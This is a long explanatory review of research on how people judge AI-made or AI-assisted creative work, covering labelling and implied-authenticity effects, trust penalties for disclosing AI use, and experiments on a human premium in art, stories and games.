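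Chen and colleagues set out four explanations for the link between liking a picture and believing a person made it, but their data can't distinguish between them. People may enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. They may instead treat being moved as evidence of a mind behind the picture. They may see something in the picture, such as an intention, that makes them both like it and think it human. Or they may just want their answers to agree. The link was strongest among people who dislike AI art, which fits the first explanation. But about two-thirds of it remained among those who like AI art most, which fits the second. Some respondents explicitly gave the second as their reason. Only 1.7% of the written reasons for pictures used terms such as "beauty" or "soul", but 80% of those accompanied a verdict of "human".

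An experiment could test the second explanation by reminding people of another source of their good mood, such as pleasant music in the room. If people had been using their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and crediting a human. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest conclusion is that people tend to credit a human when they like an unlabelled picture, for reasons not yet established. Even the evidence for that tendency comes only from readers of one blog, looking at pictures the organiser had chosen to be difficult.

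People who dislike a work tend to suspect that AI made it. In the art test, when participants explained their verdict by calling a picture generic or soulless, that verdict was "human" only 22% of the time. Dibia found the same association in 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The rate was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, which can also come from human authors.

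Makers can also lose customers when people wrongly suspect them of using AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Believing that the image was AI-generated reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points, whether or not the belief was true.

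### Why doesn't silence give the maker away?

A suspicious publisher might ignore the fox picture itself and reason that the illustrator would have said so if she had drawn it herself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when this reasoning is sound. Suppose five illustrators drew 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and none of their pictures by hand. Buyers pay more for more handwork, and each illustrator can prove her share at no cost.

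If all five illustrators stay silent, buyers assume each drew the average share, 50%. The illustrators at 100% and 75% gain by proving their shares, so they disclose them. The average among the remaining three is now 25%, so the illustrator at 50% gains by disclosing too. The average then falls to 12.5%, and the illustrator at 25% also discloses. The illustrator who drew nothing has no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly infer from her silence that she drew nothing. Economists call this unravelling, because the illustrators with the highest shares leave the silent group first, until only the one with the lowest share is left.

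Unravelling depends on proof. If the illustrators can only assert how much they drew, buyers have no reason to believe them and go on assuming 50% whatever they read. The best illustrator then gains nothing by speaking, so the first step never happens, and an illustrator who stays silent may have drawn any amount by hand. Unravelling can also stall when proof costs more than it earns or when buyers don't notice who has kept quiet.

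An admission of AI use is still credible, but in this example it lowers the price, so illustrators who used AI have a reason not to disclose it. The illustrators who say nothing then include some who used AI and some who drew everything themselves but can't prove it.

Buyers who can't infer anything from a missing label have to judge a work by how common each kind of work is. They will pay only what an average work is worth, like the publisher that couldn't tell strong portfolios from weak ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reaches the same result for people buying AI products of uncertain quality.

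Few buyers know how common AI use is. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. The software detected substantial AI text (more than a quarter of the book) in 20% of the novels, a smaller amount in 17.1% and none in 62.9%. None of the novels carried a disclosure of whether it contained AI text, so readers couldn't use the lack of one to tell which novels did. If the software is right, a reader who picks one of these novels at random has about a 63% chance of getting one without AI text. The chance is lower for recent releases, because the share with substantial AI text has been rising.

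Freelancers who don't mention using AI aren't always trying to hide it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) found that the most common position among freelancers, held by 39%, was to disclose AI use only if a client asked. Many thought AI was so widely used that mentioning it would be unnecessary or even awkward. So a client can't infer from such a freelancer's silence that no AI was used.

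### What do labels on some works do to the rest?

When some makers disclose that they used AI, audiences have more reason to believe that unlabelled work is human-made. Suppose a website shows 100 illustrations, 60 of them made with AI. If none are labelled, a visitor who can't tell them apart should give each one a 40% chance of being human-made. If 18 of the AI illustrations are then labelled, 40 of the remaining 82 are human-made, so the visitor should raise the chance for each unlabelled one to about 49%. A visitor who assumes that every AI user discloses will put it at 100% and be wrong about 42 illustrations.

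If a share *h* of all works is human-made and a share *d* of AI users disclose, the chance that an unlabelled work is human-made is *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)). With *h* at 40%, the chance is 57% when half of AI users disclose, 77% when 80% do, and 93% when 95% do. A missing label is therefore good evidence of human work only when almost all AI users disclose.

Researchers first saw this problem with fact-checks. When only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, an outcome called the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

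AI labels seem to have a similar but small effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, mostly political, and asked whether the events in the pictures had happened. Six pictures were genuine photographs and six were made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Belief in the labelled pictures fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by about a fifth as much.

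That rise may have been reasonable. Genuine photographs made up 6 of the 12 pictures overall but 6 of the 9 without labels, so anyone who knew the design should have trusted an unlabelled picture more. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people judging political news posts, in which labelling some AI content also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

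In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge true and false claims, some beside human-made images and others beside AI-generated ones. People who saw AI labels on some posts were more likely than others to believe false claims that accompanied unlabelled human-made images. They were right that the images weren't AI-generated, but that was no reason to believe the claims. Labels also made people doubt true claims that accompanied AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, and suggest that pictures and text may affect people differently.

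All of these experiments concern news or misinformation. Participants judged whether an event had happened or a claim was true, and none judged a creator's skill, such as an illustrator's ability to draw. The results therefore don't establish that readers infer human authorship from a missing label in the same way, though they may well do so.

Labels could also make people more suspicious of unlabelled art, because they show that AI work is present. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered readers' trust in it only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Suppose a visitor to the invented website had assumed, as many of Deezer's respondents did about their music, that people made almost everything on it. The 18 AI labels show that this was wrong.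 If the visitor then guesses that one AI user in three discloses, they will expect 36 of the 82 unlabelled pictures to be AI work too, and their confidence that an unlabelled picture is human-made will fall from nearly 100% to 56%.

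## What happens to trust when a maker admits using AI?

In most experiments so far, people have trusted a maker who admits using AI less than one who says nothing. It is harder to tell whether they are penalising the admission or the AI use, because they usually learn of both at once.

### Thirteen experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. In all of them, participants trusted those who disclosed using AI for a piece of work less than those who didn't disclose it. The disclosers included supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and creative workers, as well as organisations such as investment funds. *I Use AI at Work*, an article by the same researchers for the Mexican business school EGADE, lists tasks ranging from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing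 advertisements. The participants included students, legal analysts and hiring managers.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports more than 5,000 participants in total and gives the size of three of the drops in trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These percentages describe average ratings, not the share of people who lost trust. On a seven-point scale, a 16% drop would lower a rating of 5 to 4.2.

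The size of a drop in trust means little unless we know what the other participants heard. In the grading experiment, according to a blog post by Glessmer (2025), students trusted the professor who disclosed AI use less than one who said nothing, and less than one who had used a teaching assistant. The second comparison is more revealing because a professor who uses an assistant also avoids doing the grading, so students can't have been objecting only to the saved effort. They may have thought an assistant would grade more accurately than software, or they may have been used to assistants.

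In Schilke and Reimann's research, as Glessmer recounts it, people trusted a person who used AI even less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann used this comparison to try to rule out doubts about the software as the only explanation. If people had worried only about the software's mistakes, they should have trusted the person at least as much, since a person can catch some of them. Schilke and Reimann attribute the difference to the person's unclear role, because observers can't tell which parts the person did or who is responsible for the result.

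The graphic designers are the closest match to the illustrator with the fox, but their 20% drop is in a single trust score that doesn't separate trust in their honesty from trust in their ability.

### Do gentler admissions cost less?

Schilke and Reimann tested several ways of softening the admission. Some disclosers said they had used AI only for proofreading, and others said a human had reviewed the output. Trust still fell in every case, Ober reports. Calling AI just a tool didn't prevent the drop either. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or required, and even when people already knew that AI was involved.

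None of these changes removed the penalty, but some may have reduced it. A drop under every wording is compatible with a much smaller drop under some of them, and another experiment suggests that wording and setting can matter a good deal. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, by someone called JT. Participants then learned that JT had written it without AI, that JT had used AI to help refine and present the thoughts in it, or that AI had written all of it without oversight. They rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

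| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

AI help with the email lowered JT's score by 0.15 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same help with the social media post lowered it by 0.79 points, and leaving the whole text to AI lowered it by about 1.4 points in both settings. The email result doesn't prove there was no penalty, since each group had only about 90 people. It is still striking because the experiment compared AI help with an explicit statement that JT had used none, which should make any penalty easier to see than a comparison with saying nothing about AI.

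The difference may exist because people expect a personal post to come from the heart, as one participant put it, and expect less of an office email. Participants in the AI groups were more likely to misremember who had written the text. Sahebi and colleagues excluded those who misremembered from the main analysis, but found the same pattern when they included them.

In the 13 experiments, the penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably and among those who thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it made no difference. EGADE calls this a form of hypocrisy, since people criticise others for doing what they do themselves. People may not realise that they judge others this way. Sahebi and colleagues' participants said it was important to disclose AI help with writing (5.40 out of 7), and on average they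 expected disclosure to leave their view of a text about the same.

### The proposed chain from disclosure to distrust

Schilke and Reimann think the penalty comes from a loss of legitimacy. People expect a person to do certain work, and they learn from a disclosure that someone has departed from that expectation. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation, and in 2026 the two researchers published a follow-up that divides legitimacy into parts.

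One proposed explanation is that an observer first notices, quickly and without much thought, that the way of working is unusual (a "loss of typicality"). This leads the observer to question, more slowly, the person's commitment (dedication to the job) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects the person's own judgment). These doubts then lower trust.

Schilke and Reimann began with written interviews, in which they asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Participants said whether they had any concerns about the social appropriateness of her disclosure. Only the 76 who did were then given descriptions of three kinds of legitimacy and asked how she might have violated each. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 10 for how much concern it expressed about typicality, commitment and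 authenticity, and the researchers checked its scores.

The answers matched the theory. Typicality scored 5.63 on the question about cognitive legitimacy (whether people accept an activity as a given), commitment scored 6.80 on pragmatic legitimacy (whether someone is useful), and authenticity scored 7.89 on moral legitimacy. No other combination scored above 3.36. But the questions partly suggested these answers. They defined cognitive legitimacy partly as being "seen as common practice", pragmatic legitimacy as doing one's job properly, and moral legitimacy as doing what is right and being sincere. Anyone who echoed the question would have produced the predicted score. The interviews therefore show that worried people can express these concerns when prompted, but not that the concerns come to mind unprompted. They also can't explain why the other 54 people saw nothing wrong.

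In the experiment that followed, 94 participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a spinning loading symbol. They all rated how typical the director's working practices were, how authentic and committed the director was, and finally how much they would trust the director, for example with a task they couldn't monitor.

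Average trust was 2.38 among those who saw the disclosure and 2.81 among the rest, a drop of 0.43, or about 15%. The averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart (*d* = 0.46). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the disclosure would be less trusting about 63% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few people, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.82.

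The result is also weaker evidence of how people would judge a designer who generates a background with AI, because the scenario was a dismissal letter written by ChatGPT. Many people would think it callous to dismiss someone that way, whatever they think of AI in general.

### What a mediation analysis can prove

Schilke and Reimann tested the chain with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For perceived commitment, the analysis first estimates *a*, the change in commitment that disclosure produces. It then estimates *b*, how much trust rises with each extra point of perceived commitment among people who saw the same version of the letter. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*. If disclosure lowers perceived commitment by one point and each point of commitment goes with half a point of trust, the indirect effect on trust is −0.5 points.

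In the warehouse experiment, the indirect effects were:

| Perception | Indirect effect on trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | −0.37 | −0.61 to −0.16 |
| Authenticity | −0.52 | −0.77 to −0.27 |
| Commitment | −0.63 | −0.89 to −0.37 |

These figures come from three separate analyses, so they overlap and can't be added together. When Schilke and Reimann analyzed all three perceptions together, typicality had almost no link of its own to trust (a coefficient of 0.02), as one would expect if it affects trust by changing the other two. Another experiment with the same design found the same pattern.

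Participants were randomly assigned to see the disclosure or not, so the experiment shows that disclosure lowered trust and each of the three perceptions. But it doesn't show that the lower perceptions reduced trust, because participants weren't randomly assigned to see the director as committed. That makes *b* only a correlation. Someone who disliked the director after reading about ChatGPT might have given lower ratings for commitment, authenticity and trust all at once, and the calculation would look the same. Someone might also have lost trust first and then rated the director as less committed as a result. Schilke and Reimann accept that the design doesn't establish the order of the steps.

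A better test would change perceived typicality directly. Researchers could tell half of the participants that most directors now draft such letters with ChatGPT. If typicality comes first in the causal chain, that information should restore some perceived commitment and authenticity, and then some trust.

### How much AI, and in what kind of writing?

Most of these experiments treat AI use as something a person either did or didn't do. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the stated amount. Each of their 261 readers in Japan saw four texts from a set of 18, which included a news report, a passage from a novel, an apology and a letter to a friend in hospital. Readers rated the author, then were told that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, in steps of ten. The page highlighted the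 sentences supposedly affected, and readers rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, and the researchers had highlighted sentences at random. The analysis covered 990 before-and-after comparisons.

Readers rated the author lower on every measure as the percentage rose. The coefficients on AI share, divided by the number of statements in each scale, were −0.54 for trustworthiness, −0.53 for likability, −0.47 for caring and −0.30 for competence. So readers lowered their view of the author's character more than their view of the author's ability. The researchers, not the authors, revealed the AI use, and they did so after readers had formed an impression, so readers may well have felt misled. One would expect a frank admission to hurt views of character less than views of ability, because it ought to earn some credit for honesty.

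The purpose of the text mattered too. This table compares the change in each rating with the change for descriptive texts, such as encyclopedia entries. Each figure is the difference in total score across the six or seven statements in a scale. A positive figure usually means the rating fell less than it did for descriptive texts, and an asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

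| Purpose | Trustworthiness | Caring | Competence | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading | 0.09 | −1.08 | 1.50* | 0.21 |
| Exploring ideas | 0.54 | 1.61* | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| Fiction and poetry | 1.08 | 0.41 | 1.34* | −0.09 |
| Letters to others | −2.00* | −3.05* | 1.85* | −3.80* |
| Reflecting on oneself | −0.39 | −0.14 | 0.80 | −1.09 |

AI use hurt the author's perceived character most, and perceived competence least, in letters of thanks and encouragement. Nakano and colleagues overstate this result when they describe AI as boosting perceived competence in these letters. Perceived competence still fell by about 2, because the coefficient of 1.85 only partly offsets the model's baseline fall of 3.87 for descriptive texts. In fiction and poetry, perceived caring fell only about half as fast as the AI share rose, which is mildly encouraging for novelists who use AI.

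Readers also explained their ratings in 929 usable comments. The most common theme, with 183 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately as an aid, and about two-thirds of these comments were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Of the 103 complaints about laziness or missing effort, 77 were about texts with a share of 50% or more. But for some texts even a small share could matter. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly contributed 10% of it.

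Another 132 comments complained of mechanical or unnatural writing. The same model had written everything, so the style can't explain why a supposedly 70% AI text reduced trust in its author more than a supposedly 10% one did. Some readers probably noticed or imagined the awkwardness only once they knew to look for it.

The readers who reacted most favourably tended to rate themselves as good at using AI, recognising it and resisting its influence. As the stated share rose, people with higher scores on these skills generally lowered their ratings less. Among the 69 comments expressing surprise or admiration at what AI could do, the average score for using AI was 9.9, compared with 4.6 for the whole sample. Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity with AI didn't help, but they measured something different from self-rated skill. Plenty of people use AI every day without feeling they are good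 at it, and confidence in one's skill may go along with the favourable attitudes that did soften the penalty in the American experiments.

### Is the penalty for honesty or for AI use?

In the warehouse experiment, the group that saw the disclosure learned both that the director had used ChatGPT and that the director was open about it. The other group learned neither, and most of them presumably assumed that the director had written the letter. Either difference could explain a gap in trust between the groups.

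Schilke and Reimann have given both explanations for the gap. Ober quotes Schilke as describing a trade-off in which a person may gain less credit for being open than they lose for what they reveal. In the follow-up, however, Schilke and Reimann write that disclosure itself triggers scrutiny, and that the effect doesn't simply reflect openness about something negative. On their account, an admission draws attention to something people might otherwise have let pass, and makes them ask whether it was proper.

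If AI use is the problem, trust should fall no matter who reveals it, and it does. In both Sahebi and colleagues' study and the Japanese study, participants learned about the AI use from the researchers, not from JT or the other authors, and trust fell. Every one of JT's readers also got a statement about authorship, so the penalty there can't come from the difference between making a statement and staying silent.

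*Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five studies of how 3,649 British participants saw people who hand tasks to AI. According to the University of Kent's summary of the results, participants thought people who used AI for social tasks, such as personal messages, made less effort and cared less. They were far less critical of people who used it to write code or organise schedules. This difference suggests that people were not reacting mainly to the admission of AI use.

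The written interviews are consistent with this. Schilke and Reimann first asked whether the manager's *disclosure* was appropriate, but the answers they print as typical are about her using ChatGPT. These respondents said she was taking the easy route or not paying attention to the candidates herself, and none criticized her for mentioning it.

The mediation results weakly suggest that people disliked what they learned from the disclosure but gave the director a little credit for honesty. The total effect of disclosure on trust was −0.43, but the indirect effect through commitment alone was −0.63. If both figures are in the units of the trust scale, the remainder is +0.20, meaning that among people who thought the director equally committed, those who had seen the disclosure trusted the director slightly more. With 94 participants, this difference could easily be noise, and it is subject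 to all the weaknesses of the mediation analysis.

The main evidence on the other side is that trust fell even when people already knew that AI was involved. If the admission told them nothing new, the act of admitting it must have lowered their trust. This finding is hard to dismiss, but people who knew that AI played a part may still have learned from the admission that it played a larger part than they thought, or that the maker chose to use it.

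People therefore seem to lose trust mostly because of the AI use itself. Disclosure is how they find out about it, and may reduce trust slightly more by drawing attention to it. A better-worded caption can help the illustrator only to a limited extent, because the publisher is mostly reacting to her use of AI. Staying silent is still a risk, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the AI use than when the maker discloses it.

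### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Other researchers have found similar penalties, but not in every case. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) lists later studies in which disclosure reduced trust or credibility in news, and one on advertising in which it had effects in both directions. All of those studies used American, Dutch or British participants, so the Japanese results are a useful addition. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment with 40 news readers, a detailed disclosure lowered trust but a one-line disclosure didn't.

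Disclosure can also lower trust in the work but not in its maker. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Those who knew from the start that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of it, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. People probably already had an opinion of the institution, whereas participants in the other studies knew almost nothing else about the director or JT. Schilke and Reimann say that their follow-up concerns first encounters and may not apply to established relationships. A publisher that has worked with the illustrator on four books can judge the illustrator on much more than one caption.

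The clearest apparent exception is *LLM or Human?* (2026), in which 69 people, most of them with doctorates or working towards one, rated summaries of machine learning papers on a scale from −2 to 2. Some knew whether a person had written the summary, AI had written it or AI had edited a person's version. Others had to guess. Average trust was higher among those who knew:

| Summary | Had to guess | Knew |
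|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In *LLM or Human?*, openness about AI use raised trust in AI-edited summaries by a large amount. Trust in fully AI-written summaries rose by only 0.03, which is too little to support the paper's conclusion that openness helped there too. All of the readers had used language models, and many probably regard AI editing as ordinary. They were also judging a text and the research behind it, and had less reason to care how diligent an unseen author had been.

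### Will the penalty fade?

If people distrust AI use because it seems improper or unusual, they should mind it less as it becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann make this prediction, arguing that once AI use is routine, a disclosure may no longer seem odd, so people may not go on to ask about commitment and authenticity. In *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025), they wrote that it was unclear whether this would happen.

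Nobody seems to have repeated the same experiment on trust in a person over several years, which would be needed to tell whether the loss of trust is changing. The 15% drop in the warehouse experiment is close to the 16% to 20% drops that the pair reported a year earlier, but the tasks were too different for this to show that nothing has changed. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) summarises the longest series of results, 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI was involved. The effect held steady from March 2023 to June 2024 while the technology advanced quickly, but 15 months is a short time for a norm to change, and the readers were judging the writing, not the writer.

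AI use has become common, but people don't seem to judge it much less harshly. The same 2025 article cites a survey of 13,000 people around the world, about half of whom had used AI at work. But frequent AI users were as hard on others as everyone else was. One explanation is that people see AI use as legitimate only if they think it is accepted, and they can't tell how many of their colleagues use AI if those colleagues keep quiet about it. The penalty may therefore help to keep itself in place, because it gives people a reason to hide their AI use, which makes AI use look rarer than it is.

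The measured penalty could also shrink without anybody becoming more tolerant. Experiments usually compare a person who discloses AI use with one who says nothing, and the silent person benefits because people assume that no AI was involved. As suspicion spreads, that benefit shrinks. For example, JT's social media post scored 5.59 without AI help and 4.80 with it. If readers think there is a 10% chance that a silent poster had AI help, they should rate the post about 5.51, which is 0.71 above the disclosed rating of 4.80. If they think the chance is 80%, they should rate it about 4.96, which is only 0.16 above.

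## Do people value a work less when they know AI made it?

Whatever the publisher thinks of the illustrator, it may value the fox differently once it knows that AI painted the forest in the background. The human premium is the extra liking, esteem or money that a work receives because people believe a person made it. Makers could earn this premium by saying their work is human-made, if buyers believe them, and might give it up by disclosing AI use.

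### The same picture with two labels

To measure this premium, researchers show people the same work, telling some that a person made it and others that AI did. If the works were different, people may prefer the human one simply because they think it is better. When researchers assign people to the two groups at random, any difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the label. Because one of the labels has to be false, researchers usually tell participants the truth at the end.

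In early experiments, people generally rated art lower when it was labelled as AI-made. In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues randomly labelled AI-made paintings as human-created or AI-created and asked people to rate how much they liked them and how beautiful, profound and valuable they were. According to The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated*, the human label raised ratings of quality and meaning, but the differences in liking and beauty were small. People were also more likely to believe a painting had a story behind it if they thought a person had painted it. Dibia cites a similar experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". Columbia Business School reports a larger effect from experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar, whose participants valued art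 62% lower when it had an AI label.

A work seems to lose less value when AI made only part of it. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued work described as a collaboration between a person and AI more than AI work but less than human work. They also gave the human partner more credit if they had first considered art that AI produced alone. People may therefore value the illustrator's half-painted fox more when they see it beside fully generated pictures than beside hand-painted ones.

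If people rate work labelled as human-made above work labelled as AI-made, they could be penalising the AI work or favouring the human work. MIT Sloan describes research by Zhang and Gosline in which people who knew the source favoured human content but showed no aversion to AI content. If that holds for illustration, the illustrator who discloses AI use would lose only the extra credit viewers had given her because they assumed she painted everything.

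### Short stories and faces

More recent results are less consistent. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of their American participants one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's AI model Claude. The story appeared under the name of an invented American writer, under Claude's name, or with no author line. Participants rated its creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and how likely they were to recommend it, on scales from 1 to 7. The average was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. These differences are small enough to be chance, and if readers were penalising AI, it is odd that the stories with no author line scored lowest.

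This result doesn't rule out a penalty. Todasco and Cesare analysed responses from 254 people in three groups, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the human label's advantage over the AI label runs from −0.2 to 0.6 points. The 16 experiments on creative writing mentioned earlier, which did find a penalty, had far more participants and could detect much smaller differences. Labels may also matter less in practice because people overlook them. Of the 300 participants in the short-fiction study, 43 couldn't correctly say who the author was supposed to be, although the whole task took about five minutes. Todasco and Cesare excluded them from the analysis.

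The labels greatly changed how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated that it took 148 minutes to write when it carried a human name, 75 with no name and 6 with Claude's. Readers who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew it was Claude's. That fits the effort heuristic, but enjoyment didn't clearly fall with the AI label, as it should have if looking effortless had spoiled the story. Readers may instead have enjoyed a story first and then assumed that it took a long time to write.

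The difference was small on average, but it depended on readers' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it than one with a human name, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference.

Mitrevska and colleagues looked for effects that people might not report in a questionnaire. They showed 30 people 240 faces, half of them photographs and half AI-generated, and tracked their eyes and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Each face carried the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. When an AI-generated face had a label, people's eyes stopped at about 4% more points but stayed at each for about 5% less time, so they spent about as long on the face overall.

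The early brain response may have been slightly stronger for faces with labels, and the later response slightly stronger when the label was false, but the margin of error for each difference included zero. Activity linked to emotional engagement did not clearly change with the label. These results give little reason to think that a label changes what people feel when they see a picture, but they aren't strong evidence against the idea either, because Mitrevska and colleagues didn't ask how much people liked the faces, and people rarely look at a portrait photograph mainly to admire the skill in it. The label was also inside the picture, so some of the extra glances may have gone to the label.

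### A real Monet with an AI label

In May 2026 an anonymous artist who goes by SHL0MS posted part of a real Monet on X and said it was an AI image in Monet's style. The picture was a crop from one of the *Water Lilies*, painted around 1915, which hangs in a Munich museum. The post carried X's "Made with AI" label and asked people to explain in detail what made the picture inferior to a real Monet. As Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, commenters complained that the composition was incoherent and the greens muddled, and one wrote more than 700 words on the picture's failings. Several people deleted their comments when they learned it was a real Monet.

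This anecdote illustrates how a label can shape criticism, because people found technical faults in a painting that museum visitors admire. However, SHL0MS asked for faults, and people who saw none had little reason to reply. No comparison group saw the same crop without the label, so nobody knows how many people would have called the greens muddled anyway. The 6.7 million in Lichtenberg's headline can't be the number of people who criticised the painting, since AInauten News' *What Makes AI Art Worth Collecting?* (2026) reports just over 600 critiques.

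Some people weren't fooled. The painter Kendric Tonn called the picture "a very credible Monet", and the art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised the brushwork of Monet's late period. To turn the stunt into an experiment, someone would have to show the crop to randomly chosen people, include the label for only half of them, and ask everyone a neutral question, such as how good the picture is.

SHL0MS later sold the exchange as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership, for just over $40,000 after 28 bids. The buyer presumably wanted to own part of the joke, so the price is weak evidence of what people will pay for pictures they believe AI made.

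### What buyers paid when they knew the designer

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran the most thorough test with real money, reported in *Creative destruction* in October 2026. It involved 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 simple computer games. 296 amateurs each designed three games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, a program that writes and changes code on request. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and had three rounds to improve it, playing the current version before each new instruction. Another 180 people who worked in creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers, did the same. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent, without testing the result.

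The amateurs then became buyers, and a later study added 549 new buyers. After trying a game, each buyer named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A spinner then picked a random price. If it was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid that price out of their bonus and played the new game. Otherwise, they paid nothing and played the plain version.

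Buyers do best by answering honestly under this rule, because their answer determines whether they buy but not what they pay. Suppose a game is worth 40 cents to someone. If they name 20 cents, they will miss a bargain when the spinner lands on 30, and if they name 60, they may have to pay 50.

The amateurs were willing to pay 47 cents on average for AI-designed games and 37 cents for games that people had designed with AI. In the later study, the professionals' games also fetched less than the AI's. Buyers rated the AI-designed games more creative and more fun. One likely reason is that the AI put more ideas into its instructions, which averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs.

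To look for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers nothing about who had designed each game. They told others whether it came from a participant working with AI or from AI on its own. If buyers care about having a person involved, the AI's lead should shrink once they know:

| Buyers | AI's lead, designer hidden | AI's lead, designer disclosed | Chance of a difference this large if disclosure had no effect |
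|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | *p* = 0.79 |
| Amateurs who had designed games | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | *p* = 0.33 |

Across all buyers, the lead shrank by 0.8 cents, a tiny human premium that could easily be noise. Buyers in the later study correctly recalled who had designed 92.8% of the games, so they hadn't simply ignored the information. Telling them their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

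The experiment rules out a large premium but not a modest one. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from −5 to 7 cents. Seven cents would be nearly a fifth of what the amateurs offered for a typical human-designed game, an increase many illustrators would welcome. Among the amateurs alone, the premium could be as high as 13 cents. They may have cared more because they knew what the work involved and might have sympathised with other designers, but the data can't confirm this.

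### Why do ratings and payments disagree?

One reason is that people can say they value human work without giving anything up for it. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared ratings with real choices by the same 654 Americans. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half were told that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest were left to assume that Brown had. Abel and Johnson stopped the story before the ending and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A random draw made the answers binding, much as in the games experiment.

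Readers who knew ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on a combined scale, and authenticity and literary merit had some of the biggest drops. But the two groups spent about the same time reading, and their average offers for the ending differed by 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in work. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful. Among these people, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but barely changed what they offered.

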